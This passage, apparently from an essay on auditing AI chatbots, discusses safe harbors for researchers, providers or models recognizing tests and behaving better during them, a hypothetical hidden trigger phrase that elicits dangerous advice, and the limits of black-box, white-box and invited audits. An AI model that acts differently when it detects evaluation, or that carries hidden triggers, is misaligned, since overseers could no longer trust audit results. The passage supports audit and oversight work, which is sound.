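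*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) contrasts AI safety research with security research, for which Congress already encourages companies to offer protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, published a safe harbor for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to offer protections similar to those in the Justice Department's policy. The safe harbor depends on companies choosing to adopt it.

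In March 2026, OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems that do not qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Such a program is better suited to reporting a clear failure than to reporting that a chatbot refuses one group's questions 5 percentage points more often, particularly if the auditor had to break the terms of service to find this out.

### When the provider recognizes the test

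Approving auditors' accounts in advance lets the company identify them, and it could then give auditors safer or more accurate answers than other users get.

Car makers have done something similar. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

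Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to ordinary users at rate f and to recognized test accounts at rate g. If the provider recognizes a share d of the test messages, the auditor will observe

observed rate = (1 − d) × f + d × g

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 percent of its answers to ordinary users but never in answers to messages recognized as tests, and the provider recognizes 80 percent of the auditor's messages, the auditor will observe a rate of 2 percent. Recognition also weakens the evidence from audits that find no failures. After 299 answers without a failure, an auditor would normally conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but with 80 percent recognition, the rate for ordinary users could be almost 5 percent. If the provider recognizes every message, the audit sets no upper limit on the rate for ordinary users.

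Differences between groups would also shrink. True rates of 10 and 15 percent would appear as 2 and 3 percent. The auditor would then need about 3,800 answers per condition, instead of 683, to detect the difference with the usual 80 percent power.

A provider may treat test accounts differently from ordinary ones without intending to. A spam filter may slow down or block an account that sends many messages, and a usage limit may switch the account to another model. If the provider bans more accounts in one condition than in another, the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable, so the auditor should report how many accounts were lost in each condition.

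The model itself may also recognize a test from the text. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared a random test with a random real conversation, it rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Using ordinary accounts does not prevent this, so auditors have another reason to draw prompts from real conversations.

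### What manipulation-proof auditing proves

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that answers the auditor's questions with one model and later replaces it with another. The replacement must give the same answers to every question the auditor asked, but can behave differently on other questions.

Let H be the set of models the company could use, h* the model it used during the audit, and S the set of questions the auditor asked. The models that could replace h* without contradicting the audit are

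V = {h in H : h(x) = h*(x) for every x in S}

Let μ(h) be the quantity the auditor wants to know about a model, such as its refusal rate. An estimate m is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if

|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε for every h in V

The auditor therefore has to choose questions that leave the company little freedom, even if it knows all of them afterward.

This is possible when the company's options are simple. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income cutoff, and there are 1,000 possible incomes. The auditor can ask about the middle income, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the cutoff, and the lender cannot change its approval rate without changing one of the ten answers.

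If the lender uses a flexible model that can approve or reject each income independently, ten answers don't determine any of the other 990. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove more generally that if a platform's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions does better than random sampling at estimating measures such as demographic parity. Demographic parity compares how often two groups receive a favorable decision.

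The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the audited questions make up a share s of all use and a share f of their answers are failures. If the company can change everything else, the overall failure rate can be anywhere from

s × f to s × f + (1 − s)

If the audit covers 0.1 percent of use and finds no failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9 percent.

These proofs concern models that sort cases into categories and always give the same answer to the same question. Chatbots are harder to audit because they write open-ended text and can answer the same question differently each time. Large language models, combined with filters that a company can change separately, are probably close to the case where the platform can fit almost anything. Random samples are still useful, because the worst case requires the company to know which questions to protect. If the auditor chooses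 questions at random, keeps them private and uses accounts that get the same treatment as other users, the ordinary margins of error apply to the period of the audit.

Unannounced accounts make it harder for the provider to single out the test, which a careful choice of questions cannot do. An auditor who also has an announced account can send the same prompts from both kinds at the same time and compare the answers with a permutation test that shuffles whole accounts. A difference suggests that the provider's system treats known auditors differently, although a filter or account setting could also be responsible. Finding no difference is only weak evidence of equal treatment, because the provider may have recognized the unannounced accounts too.

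Governments also test without warning, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports covert tests of common AI platforms by the US Government Accountability Office.

### What outside tests cannot find

Even if the provider treats an auditor like any other user, the auditor can learn little from questions and answers about why the system responded as it did. When a chatbot declines a request, the model may have refused, a filter may have stopped the question, or the interface may have removed the answer. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers often cannot tell which happened.

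Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need two further kinds of access. The first, *white-box access*, lets auditors inspect the model's internal numbers and calculations. They can compute which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, which finds failures faster than trial and error. They can also train the model a little more to check for dangerous abilities that its safety training only hides.

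*Outside-the-box access* covers documents about the system, such as its training data, design and internal test results. For example, an auditor who knows that a chatbot's training data contained few medical questions from older people can check its answers to such questions for errors.

An auditor who can only query a model may miss behavior that has a rare trigger. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only when a message contains a particular phrase, which occurs in one message in 10 million. An auditor who asked a million random questions would have about a 10 percent chance of using it. With access to the training data, the auditor might find the phrase directly.

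Auditors with white-box access still need outside tests, because a model's internal calculations do not show what the whole product does for a logged-in user with memory, web search and filters, or how often users ask the questions that cause trouble. An auditor estimating how often a chatbot gives users wrong medical advice would get better evidence from a good sample of answers from the chat interface than from access to the model alone.

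### Invited auditors

Deep access usually requires the company's consent. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The publication terms differ from those of an outside audit:

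| | Who selects the auditor | What the auditor sees | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited audit | The auditor | What a user sees | No agreed review by the company |
| Vetted researcher under the DSA | A regulator, after an application | Data approved for research on systemic risks | The researcher must publish the results but protect personal data and trade secrets |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
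| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Invited auditors can examine systems that the public has never used and that sock puppets cannot reach. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The access is similarly close, but METR has it through an agreement with Anthropic, without a bank examiner's legal authority. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

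Longpre and colleagues warn that companies may favor researchers who share their views or already have contacts there. An evaluator that wants to keep its access also has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if the company applies no pressure. Publication rights only partly solve this problem. Readers cannot judge how important a redacted passage was, and a delayed report may describe a model that users no longer have.

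Independence matters for choosing the questions as well as for the right to publish the answers. An outside auditor can investigate a failure that the company would prefer to leave out of the agreed scope. But independence doesn't guarantee a good audit, and an outsider with 20 badly chosen prompts has weaker evidence than an invited evaluator with a sound sample.

### Audits that a platform must support

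Imana and colleagues propose a middle route, in which the law requires a platform to help but an outside researcher chooses the test. They designed it for social media, where outside audits had progressed slowly. The first evidence of bias in online ad delivery came in 2013, but a test that could separate discrimination from differences in job qualifications came only in 2021. Auditors could not see how the platform's algorithm rated each ad for each person, and competing advertisers and users' own behavior also affected who saw the ads.

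In their design, an audit has four steps:

1. The auditor submits a piece of content, such as a job ad, and a list of users whose gender or other traits the auditor knows.
2. The platform calculates how relevant its algorithm considers the ad to each user.
3. The platform adds random noise to the scores and returns them without revealing its code or model.
4. The auditor compares the scores between groups.

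The noise provides *differential privacy*, a limit on how much the results can reveal about any one person. If D and D′ are two sets of data that differ in one person's information, then for every possible set of results R,

P(results from D are in R) ≤ e^ε × P(results from D′ are in R)

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. Imana and colleagues found that, for the measure they studied, an auditor needs about four times as many samples with this noise, and at most 6.34 times as many.

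A chatbot version could send an auditor's questions through the accounts of consenting users, with their own memories and settings, and return noisy grades instead of the answers. This would avoid relying on simulated users, who only roughly resemble real ones. If the same factors applied, an audit that needs 683 answers per condition would need about 2,700, or at most 4,331. But the factors come from one measure of bias in job ads, so a chatbot audit would need its own calculation.

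The platform would still compute the results, so a dishonest platform could alter them before adding the noise. The auditor could check for this by asking some of the same users to send the questions themselves and share the answers. If their answers differ from the platform's results by more than noise and ordinary variation can explain, the regulator would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.
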